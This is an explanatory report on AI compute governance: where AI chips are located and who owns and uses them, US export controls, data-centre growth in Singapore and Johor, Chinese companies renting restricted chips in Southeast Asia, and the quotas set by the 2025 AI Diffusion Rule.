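# Compute governance and taxation: how rules on chip location, cloud rental and compute taxes move AI capability between countries

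## What AI compute is, where it stands and who can use it

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, housed by the thousands in data centres. Compute governance uses law and public money to influence who gets that power. Governments license chip exports, set conditions for data centres, control the rental of chips over a network, limit which suppliers public bodies may use, and tax the business or exempt it. Chips are easier to control than most things in AI because they are expensive, scarce physical goods that very few companies can make. A finished model, by contrast, is a computer file that its holder can copy across a border in minutes.

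### Chips, clusters and the habit of renting

An AI chip carries out many simple calculations at the same time, mostly the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Most of these companies design their chips but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips.

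Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs many chips. Engineers mount chips in servers and link the servers with fast networks so that thousands of chips can work on a single job. The linked servers are called a cluster, and the building that houses, powers and cools them is called a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon set up for the AI developer Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

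Developers use clusters mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it requires more compute as the number of customers grows. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that loses access to chips can therefore test fewer ideas and serve fewer people, in addition to losing the ability to train its next model.

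Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, companies that rent out compute over a network. The largest are called hyperscalers, and newer firms that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic $6.8 billion. A one-year rental of an Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, a chip that runs day and night costs its user about $17,500 a year. Renting suits a company like OpenAI, whose computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, because the provider finds the site, the electricity and the capital.

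The drawback of renting compute is that users depend on its owner and on market prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly prices rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another belonging to xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX.

### Host, owner and user

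Renting can split the roles of host, owner and user of AI chips between countries, where a single company in a single country might otherwise fill all three. For example, an American cloud company could fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and rent them to a software company in Shanghai. Malaysia would be the host, the American company the owner and the Chinese company the user. The Chinese company could train a model on the chips remotely, without bringing them into China, then download the model and run it at home.

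Each of the three governments controls part of this arrangement. Malaysia can refuse the building permit or the power connection, the United States can block the chip exports or give orders to the American company, and China can tell its developer which suppliers to avoid. Each part of the example is ordinary enough on its own. American hyperscalers fairly often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent compute offshore, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

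The same split appears across the wider industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared the positions that each country's companies hold in the AI supply chain with the activity on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies have links to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself, and the Malaysian example supports this.

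Ownership can be hard to determine even before any compute is rented out. Outside investors or a property developer may own part of a data centre through a joint venture. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so there can be two companies between a chip and its users. A rule that requires "the provider" to check its customers has to specify which of the two companies that is.

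### Two units: H100-equivalents and TPP

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is misleading. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on each chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers (numbers eight binary digits long). The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, about two-thirds as many as an H100, so the 700,000 chips in Indiana count as only about 470,000 H100e.

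American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one takes its operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 this gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 15,800. The multiplication by bit length puts chips on a common scale when they work on numbers of different lengths. A chip that performed 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second would have a TPP of 16,000, almost the same as the H100's, although it performs only about half as many operations. For chips that both measures rate at 8 bits, the conversion is simple: multiply H100e by 15,832 to get TPP, and divide to go back. A TPUv7 comes out at roughly 36,400.

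Both units describe a chip's theoretical speed. Its actual speed when running a model also depends on its memory, its network connections and the job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests. Two chips with the same TPP may therefore be worth quite different amounts to a company that mainly answers customers' requests.

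### Where the compute is

Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because a chip takes weeks or months to go from the seller to a working data centre. Epoch AI puts the operating stock at about 16 million if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six. The capacity the industry adds each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

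Most AI compute is in the United States. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the group's work, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. The American lead is still widening. The US share of new compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has a larger share of the world's chips, about 18 percent, but many of them are weaker models.

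Ownership is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, less than that of any top American hyperscaler.

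The two Chinese figures, 10 percent and 5 percent, differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because the ownership figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies bought openly would raise their share to about 8 percent of all compute sold. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, which may be substantial.

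Use is the hardest of the three to measure because companies seldom disclose it. Epoch AI estimates it for five leading American developers from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own study of large data centres.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
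| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or a little under 40 percent of the operating stock if that stock was 16 million. The rest goes to smaller developers, openly available models, and older kinds of AI such as the systems that choose advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, so under any rule that counts chips by owner, two of the world's leading AI developers would appear to have almost no chips.

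The table also shows roughly how far China is behind the United States. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using more compute than all Chinese companies together had openly bought. The two amounts are about equal if the median estimate for smuggled chips is included. Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For now, a Chinese developer that wants compute on the American scale must either own foreign chips or use those in someone else's data centre.

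### How US export control works

The main American instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations specify which goods need a licence for which destinations, and what presumption officials start from when they review an application. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial it can expect a refusal unless it persuades them otherwise.

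In October 2022 BIS imposed new controls on advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. Its stated aim was to keep China from using them to modernise its armed forces and extend its surveillance. The rule also included end-use controls, which depend on both where an item is going and what the buyer intends to do with it, such as building a supercomputer.

Because the chips are made in Taiwan, a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if American technology or software was used to make them, either directly or through the factory's equipment, so a chip can need an American licence even if it has never been in the United States.

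A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the controls, effective November 17, 2023. The new rule extended the licence requirement to many more destinations. Applications to send chips to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, face a presumption of denial. Applications for the other destinations have a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This headquarters test targets foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company gains little by sending its chips to a branch in Singapore.

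Companies complained to BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that cautious firms would stop legal trade. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's worry that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones forced out by the rule. BIS simplified the technical thresholds but defended how quickly it had imposed the rule, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up. That argument has some merit, since a control on physical goods doesn't affect goods that have already arrived.

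The headquarters test applies to the company that receives a chip, so it does not cover a developer who rents access to one. In the Malaysian example, the recipient is an American cloud company, and the developer in Shanghai receives only a login. A separate measure, the US remote-access rule of November 2026, covers rental.

### Where a government can act

Governments can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the user. The first is the sale of the chip, where the United States has the strongest position because American companies design most of the chips and US jurisdiction extends to those chips abroad. That position weakens with each delivery. The second point comes once the chips are installed. The host country then has more control over them, because it controls land, planning permission and the electricity grid, and because a data centre full of servers is difficult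 to move. The third point is access. A government with authority over a cloud provider can require it to check its customers and cut some of them off, while the hardware stays where it is.

The user's own government can influence the choice of supplier, for instance by telling public offices whose cloud they may buy from. A government can also place a tax or a tax break on payments for the chip, the building and its power, the rented hours or the model's answers. A licensing officer can refuse permission, whereas a tax only makes an activity more expensive, and some of the companies in this market can afford a very high tax.

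## Southeast Asia: Singapore's pause, Johor's growth and Chinese tenants

Singapore stopped releasing land for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and this influenced which country would host them. In the years that followed, Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, became one of Asia's largest data centre markets. Chinese companies went to Malaysia and neighbouring Indonesia in those years to rent American AI chips that US export controls stopped them from buying.

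### Singapore's pause on new data centres

Singapore imposed the pause through its control of land. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily release no State land for data centres and would stop their development on existing State land. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question, attributes the pause to the industry's rapid growth and its use of electricity and water. In the five years to early 2021 the government had approved 768 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity on industrial State land, up from 307 MW in the previous five years. Capacity here means the electrical power that a data centre's computers can draw. The reply does not mention AI, and capacity figures don't distinguish AI from other uses, such as storing bank records.

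Data centres that were already running stayed open. The *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry counted more than 70 of them in 2021, totalling about 1,000 MW. It also announced that the government had finished its review and would be "more selective". In May 2024 the government set a goal of adding at least 300 MW, about two years' growth at the old pace. Singapore now hosts around 1,400 MW, according to *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a proposed law would require a licence for every data centre of 3 MW or more. The formal pause ended in 2022, but a company would still struggle to get a very large site in Singapore.

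### Johor's growth, and how much of it the pause explains

Published figures for Johor differ widely because they measure different things. The property consultancy Knight Frank counts live capacity (Mustaffa, *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*, 2026). The market research firm DC Byte (2024) also includes sites under construction and projects in early planning. Malaysian ministers usually give the power that data centres draw nationwide (The Star, *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025; EdgeProp, *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister*, 2026). The largest figure, from the consultancy JLL, covers everything that developers plan (AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026).

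| Date | Area | MW | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Johor | 10 | Live capacity | Mustaffa |
| February 2024 | Johor | Over 1,500 | Live, under construction, committed and early-stage | DC Byte |
| December 2024 | Malaysia | 434.5 | Power drawn | The Star |
| April 2026 | Malaysia | 1,102 | Power drawn, out of 2,050 MW approved | EdgeProp |
| August 2026 | Johor | 1,110 | Live capacity | Mustaffa |
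| July 2026 | Johor | 7,000 | Capacity once developers finish all current plans | AsiaOne |

Johor added 1,100 MW of live capacity in about five years, more than Singapore's entire stock in 2021. A rough calculation shows that Singapore's pause probably contributed less to this growth than news reports commonly suggest. AsiaOne, for instance, describes Johor as the US$35 billion beneficiary of the moratorium.

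If Singapore had kept approving capacity at its average rate for the five years to early 2021, about 154 MW a year, three more years would have brought some 460 MW, a little over 40 percent of what Johor added. The rate before the pause was probably higher, because those five years include part of the pause. If all the approvals came before the middle of 2019, the rate was nearer 220 MW a year and the displaced capacity about 660 MW, or 60 percent of Johor's growth. The share would reach 100 percent if approvals had kept rising 2.5-fold every five years, but the government intervened because it doubted that the island could support such growth. Even the lower figures assume that every displaced project went to Johor, and some went to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

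The timing fits a mixed explanation too. Johor's first data centre opened in 2020, and the operator GDS broke ground on a large campus there in April 2022, according to the trade publication w.media's *Johor*. Most of the projects in DC Byte's 2024 count had appeared within the previous three years, so the pipeline formed largely during the pause and just after it. But Malaysian data centres more than doubled their power draw between the end of 2024 and April 2026, years after the pause ended and during a worldwide rush to build for AI.

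Abundant land, cheaper power and overland cable links to Singapore also drew companies to Johor, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). Malaysia offers a tax allowance worth 60 to 100 percent of qualifying capital spending for projects that meet efficiency and sustainability standards. But the allowance and power from the national utility are available in both Johor and the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur, so they can't explain much of the gap between the two regions. The minister's figures for the end of 2024 show eight data centres with 108 MW in the Klang Valley and eleven projects with 2,248 MW in Johor, about twenty times as much capacity. Land may explain some of the gap, but the most obvious difference is that Johor is next to Singapore, which already had the customers and the international cables.

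The pause seems to have determined where the first wave of building went, while cheap inputs and the AI boom account for most of the later growth. The pause did little to change who owned data centres in the region. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all invested in Johor, and Singapore's ministry had named Alibaba among the companies with data centres in Singapore.

### Malaysia's own limits

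Within a few years, Johor ran into the same problems as Singapore. Malaysia's central bank calculates that a 50 MW data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. The head of the state investment agency told Mustaffa that Johor's utilities had to bring forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40 percent of the state's electricity demand by 2035. Early in 2026, residents near one site in southern Johor held what AsiaOne describes as the country's first protests against a data centre.

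Johor had already begun to restrict data centres. In April 2024 it created a committee of 20 agencies that examines a project's demand for water and electricity before the developer can seek planning permission. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* reports that applicants for the 19 centres now operating asked for 73.1 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.3 million, or 29 percent. Late in 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre because they could need up to 50 million litres a day. New projects must also show where their electricity will come from, and officials increasingly expect it to be renewable.

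A national Data Centre Task Force, which began work in 2025, runs similar checks. It struggles with electricity because developers reserve far more than they use. In April 2026 the country's data centres drew 54 percent of their approved maximum. Some of the gap is normal, since a new building fills up gradually, but *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that the Energy Commission suspected speculative applications. A developer that reserves power without a customer keeps other applicants waiting and may leave the utility with equipment that nobody pays for. The government wants data centres to reach 85 percent of the demand they declare.

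Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the government has stopped new applications from data centre operators that merely want cheap water and energy, while projects that bring AI and high technology are "easily approved" (EdgeProp, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*). This policy steers Malaysia's scarce power towards data centres full of AI chips, which are the most exposed to American export rules. State governments don't always follow the federal lead. In October 2026 a federal minister complained that some projects still won approval without regard to the available water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

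Tighter limits in Johor may push data centre development elsewhere, as Singapore's pause did. Economists use the term "leakage" for activity that moves to a place a rule does not reach. An analyst at the property firm Savills told AsiaOne of growing interest in Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses. But Thailand has temporarily halted many data centre projects while it writes national standards for power and water.

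### Why renting a restricted chip was lawful

The US licence requirement applies when a chip is exported or later transferred to someone else abroad, and BIS did not treat rental as either. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes such rentals as perfectly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States.

When BIS licensed chips for a foreign data centre, it could still have made the licence conditional on who would use them. Tan finds that BIS did not do so under President Biden, and that the second Trump administration at first continued this approach. BIS had less power inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended export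 controls to remote access. Its sponsors evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover rental.

The United States had reasons to leave rental unrestricted. Rental kept Chinese developers as paying customers of American technology, and Washington could still threaten to restrict it later. It may also have helped American intelligence agencies, which can collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan suggests that Chinese companies mostly rented in third countries partly because they knew Washington could watch them more easily on American soil. The US government adopted a rule restricting remote access in November 2026, so the deals described below were made under the earlier law.

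### Documented rentals

The best-documented case is a small one, in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia may not sell these chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a company in the United States that builds servers. Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, for the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Once INF Tech had signed, Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres, each holding 72 chips, for about $100 million. The servers were in place by October 2025.

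None of the companies in the contract was on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal. There were still grounds for suspicion, because some people claim that Aivres partly belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government has blacklisted for working with China's armed forces. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai also attended the negotiations. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research.

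ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned a much larger cluster in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud. According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, it would have about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion. Aivres was again the supplier. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and that Nvidia said ByteDance's use would be legal if the builders had complied with US export controls. Aolani said it then had about $100 million of hardware, so the plan would expand that about 25-fold. Aolani would therefore depend heavily on ByteDance, but US law applied to the owner of the chips rather than its customer.

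In Johor, the data centre's owner, the operator of the chips and their user could be three separate companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), an article in Singapore's Business Times, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Chinese companies also rent chips outside Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

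### Estimating the total

Nobody publishes a count of rented chips, so analysts have tried to estimate it from reports like these. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts total Chinese compute at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of that is inside China, including smuggled chips. Chinese companies can access the remaining 1.03 million or so remotely, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

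ChinaTalk estimated the remote part with a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draws a random value from every range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result. Some inputs were fairly firm, such as the number of chips at INF Tech's site. The inputs for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects across Southeast Asia, and for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, were wide ranges based on tender documents and news reports. The most important input is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs with ByteDance. A multiplier then raises the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

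The result depends on the accuracy of those ranges, and the multiplier in particular is a judgement about things that are by definition unobserved. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, which puts INF Tech's chips at about 5,800 H100e, ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani at 90,000 and Tencent's Japanese contract at 37,500. These known deals total about 133,000 H100e, or 13 percent of the median. The other 87 percent depends on the multiplier and the other large inputs, which cover projects whose size is less certain.

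In a second article of the same title, ChinaTalk approached the Chinese total from the demand side. It estimated that serving China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so the country would need about 431,000 for the purpose. Adding 128,000 for training gives roughly 558,000. The last step assumes that only 20 percent of China's whole fleet is at work at any moment, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

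558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The match with the first article is limited evidence because the estimate depends heavily on the percentage chosen. It would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent, and ChinaTalk considers all three percentages plausible. The estimate at 30 percent is almost exactly the amount that the first article places inside China, so in that case Chinese companies could meet their entire estimated demand without renting abroad. The demand-side article therefore supports the general size of the Chinese total but can't confirm the million that ChinaTalk attributes to rental.

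*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets bounds instead. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. King removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduced the figure to about 9 million. Chinese companies could conceivably rent that much on the world market, but only if they outbid every other customer. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

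Unreported deals would raise the real figure above King's lower bound, while planned clusters that were not yet running would lower it. A fair reading of both sources seems to be between half a million and a little over a million H100e. The middle of that range is about the amount that Meta's AI laboratory alone was using at the end of 2025, which is modest by American standards but large by Chinese ones. According to King, ChinaTalk's median would raise the compute available to China by at least 80 percent.

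### Training models at a distance

How much this compute matters depends partly on what Chinese companies can do with it. ChinaTalk argued that network delay probably rules out large-scale training on the rented chips. A reader commented on the article that delay should not be a problem, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

A developer in China can train a model in Johor with little trouble from network delay. The chips in a cluster must exchange results constantly during training, and a slow connection would leave most of them waiting, but those connections run inside the data centre. The developer sends in code and data, checks on progress and collects the finished model. Shanghai is roughly 4,000 kilometres from Johor, and a signal in optical fibre makes the round trip in about 40 milliseconds, which an engineer would hardly notice. Delay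 would be a serious problem only if a company split a single training run between clusters in both countries, and a company with enough chips in Johor has no need to do that.

Chinese data rules are a more plausible constraint, though probably a partial one. They would most affect records of Chinese users, such as chatbot conversations, which developers use to refine a model. Much of the data for the earlier, larger stage of training is public text that a company can collect anywhere. A developer could therefore train a model abroad on public text, then bring it back to China and refine it on user data.

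Press reports also point to training. Tan cites reports that INF Tech's chips in Indonesia were for training AI systems and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on such chips for their most advanced models. The Standard's report on Aolani says that ByteDance wanted the cluster for AI research. These accounts rest heavily on unnamed sources, but they agree with one another. Chinese companies also had a clear incentive to train abroad, because training needs the best chips and the best ones they could lawfully use were there.

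Tan doubts that a cluster as small as INF Tech's matters much, because 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of the newest American models. It is less true of the models that made Chinese developers famous. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, which count as one H100e each. INF Tech's cluster can supply about

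2,304 × 2.5 × 24 ≈ 138,000 H100e-hours a day,

so at the same efficiency it could repeat that run in about 20 days. ByteDance's planned cluster could do it in less than two. The comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final run, which can use more compute than the run itself. Still, a single rented site was evidently large enough to train a serious model.

### What the host countries gained

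Investment is the most visible gain. Malaysia approved 60 data centre projects on the peninsula between the creation of its task force in 2025 and 1 November 2026, worth a combined RM368 billion, or about US$90 billion. But only four were operating and 43 were still being planned, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. Much of the money also goes back abroad. Indosat, for example, paid an American supplier $100 million for server racks.

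Data centres create few jobs for the money invested. Malaysia's trade ministry counts 8,435 jobs in the industry so far. It estimates that a 200 MW data centre employs 1,600 to 2,400 people at a time during the 18 to 36 months of construction, then 200 to 400 permanent staff. At one or two permanent staff per megawatt, Johor's 1,110 MW would support about 1,100 to 2,200 jobs on site, and the full 7,000 MW would support at most 14,000. An official responsible for investment in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, told AsiaOne that such projects had historically brought "limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor now requires 30 percent local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

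Public revenue is harder to judge. Data centres pay for land, water and a lot of electricity, and they may eventually pay substantial tax on their profits. The national tax allowance postpones or reduces this tax, and it is most generous to projects with the highest capital spending. Among AI data centres, those are the ones with the most imported chips.

Indonesia has the clearer example of local use. *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’* (Lim, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Indosat and the technology company GoTo launched a language model with 70 billion parameters that can converse in several of the country's languages. Indosat has also opened an AI centre at a university in Yogyakarta with Nvidia and the Indonesian government. Income from foreign tenants may help a company like Indosat pay for such work, but the chips that INF Tech rents did not train the model,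 because they arrived months after its launch. Foreign customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute on contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan, and the chips will be old by the time those contracts end.

Hosting data centres also exposed the hosts to American rules that they do not control. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that by mid-November 2026, with new American controls possible, banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are most at risk. The Malaysian government has told operators to comply with the American rules and is considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and the chips they use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor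 data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

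## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: national quotas for AI chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States tried to limit how much AI compute most countries could hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, including Malaysia and Indonesia, where buyers had generally not needed one. The bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

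### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some denser chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the higher threshold. How BIS would treat a sale depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

The United States and 18 partners formed the favoured group. Ten partners were members of the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments guard against diversion (the onward movement of chips to a forbidden buyer) and whose companies seemed likely to use AI in line with American and allied interests. A company based in one of these places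 could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model.

For Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, nothing changed. They still faced a presumption of denial.

Most of the world's countries were in a middle group, including India, Israel, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the other 17 members of the European Union. The headquarters test, which BIS had used against Chinese companies in 2023, now also applied to companies from friendly countries, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the German exemption.

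### The quota and the exception for small orders

Every country in the middle group received the same quota, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

Officials would presume approval of license applications until the chips they had licensed for a country reached its quota, then refuse further applications. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total. The quota did not depend on a country's size, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same quota as Iceland.

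The quota was small by the industry's standards. OpenAI alone was using about 35 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The cluster ByteDance planned with Aolani Cloud, at roughly 90,000 H100e, would have needed 1.8 times Malaysia's entire three-year quota.

A government could get its country's quota raised to up to double, or about 99,800 H100s, if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule's list of countries that had done so was empty on publication.

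Small orders needed no licence. A buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it bought directly rather than through a distributor and certified that it was within the limit. BIS combined all purchases under the same ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. These orders did not count toward the quota, which covered only licensed chips. Ten unrelated buyers using the full allowance for three years would have brought in 807 million TPP, slightly more than the quota. BIS could tolerate this because it was mainly worried about large clusters, and the exception spread chips among many owners.

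### Approved operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS vets these data-centre operators in advance, and they can then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into universal and national status.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the favoured group. One approval let a company build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its AI compute outside the favoured group and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. These ratios applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. OpenAI owns almost none of the compute it uses, so it would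 have had no ratio to meet, but Microsoft and Oracle, which rent compute to it, would have.

National status was open to companies from any country except Macau and the D:5 group. Each approval covered one country and capped the company's chips there at a set amount rather than a ratio. This cap rose every quarter until the start of 2027. Chips obtained under national status did not count towards the country's quota, and several companies could hold the status in the same country. The quota therefore limited what unapproved buyers could get, and BIS said it hoped this would encourage them to seek approval.

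| Limit | TPP | H100s | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | One buyer |
| National quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | Licensed chips in one country |
| National quota, doubled | 1,580 million | 99,800 | Licensed chips in one country |
| National status, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | One company in one country |
| National status, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | One company in one country |
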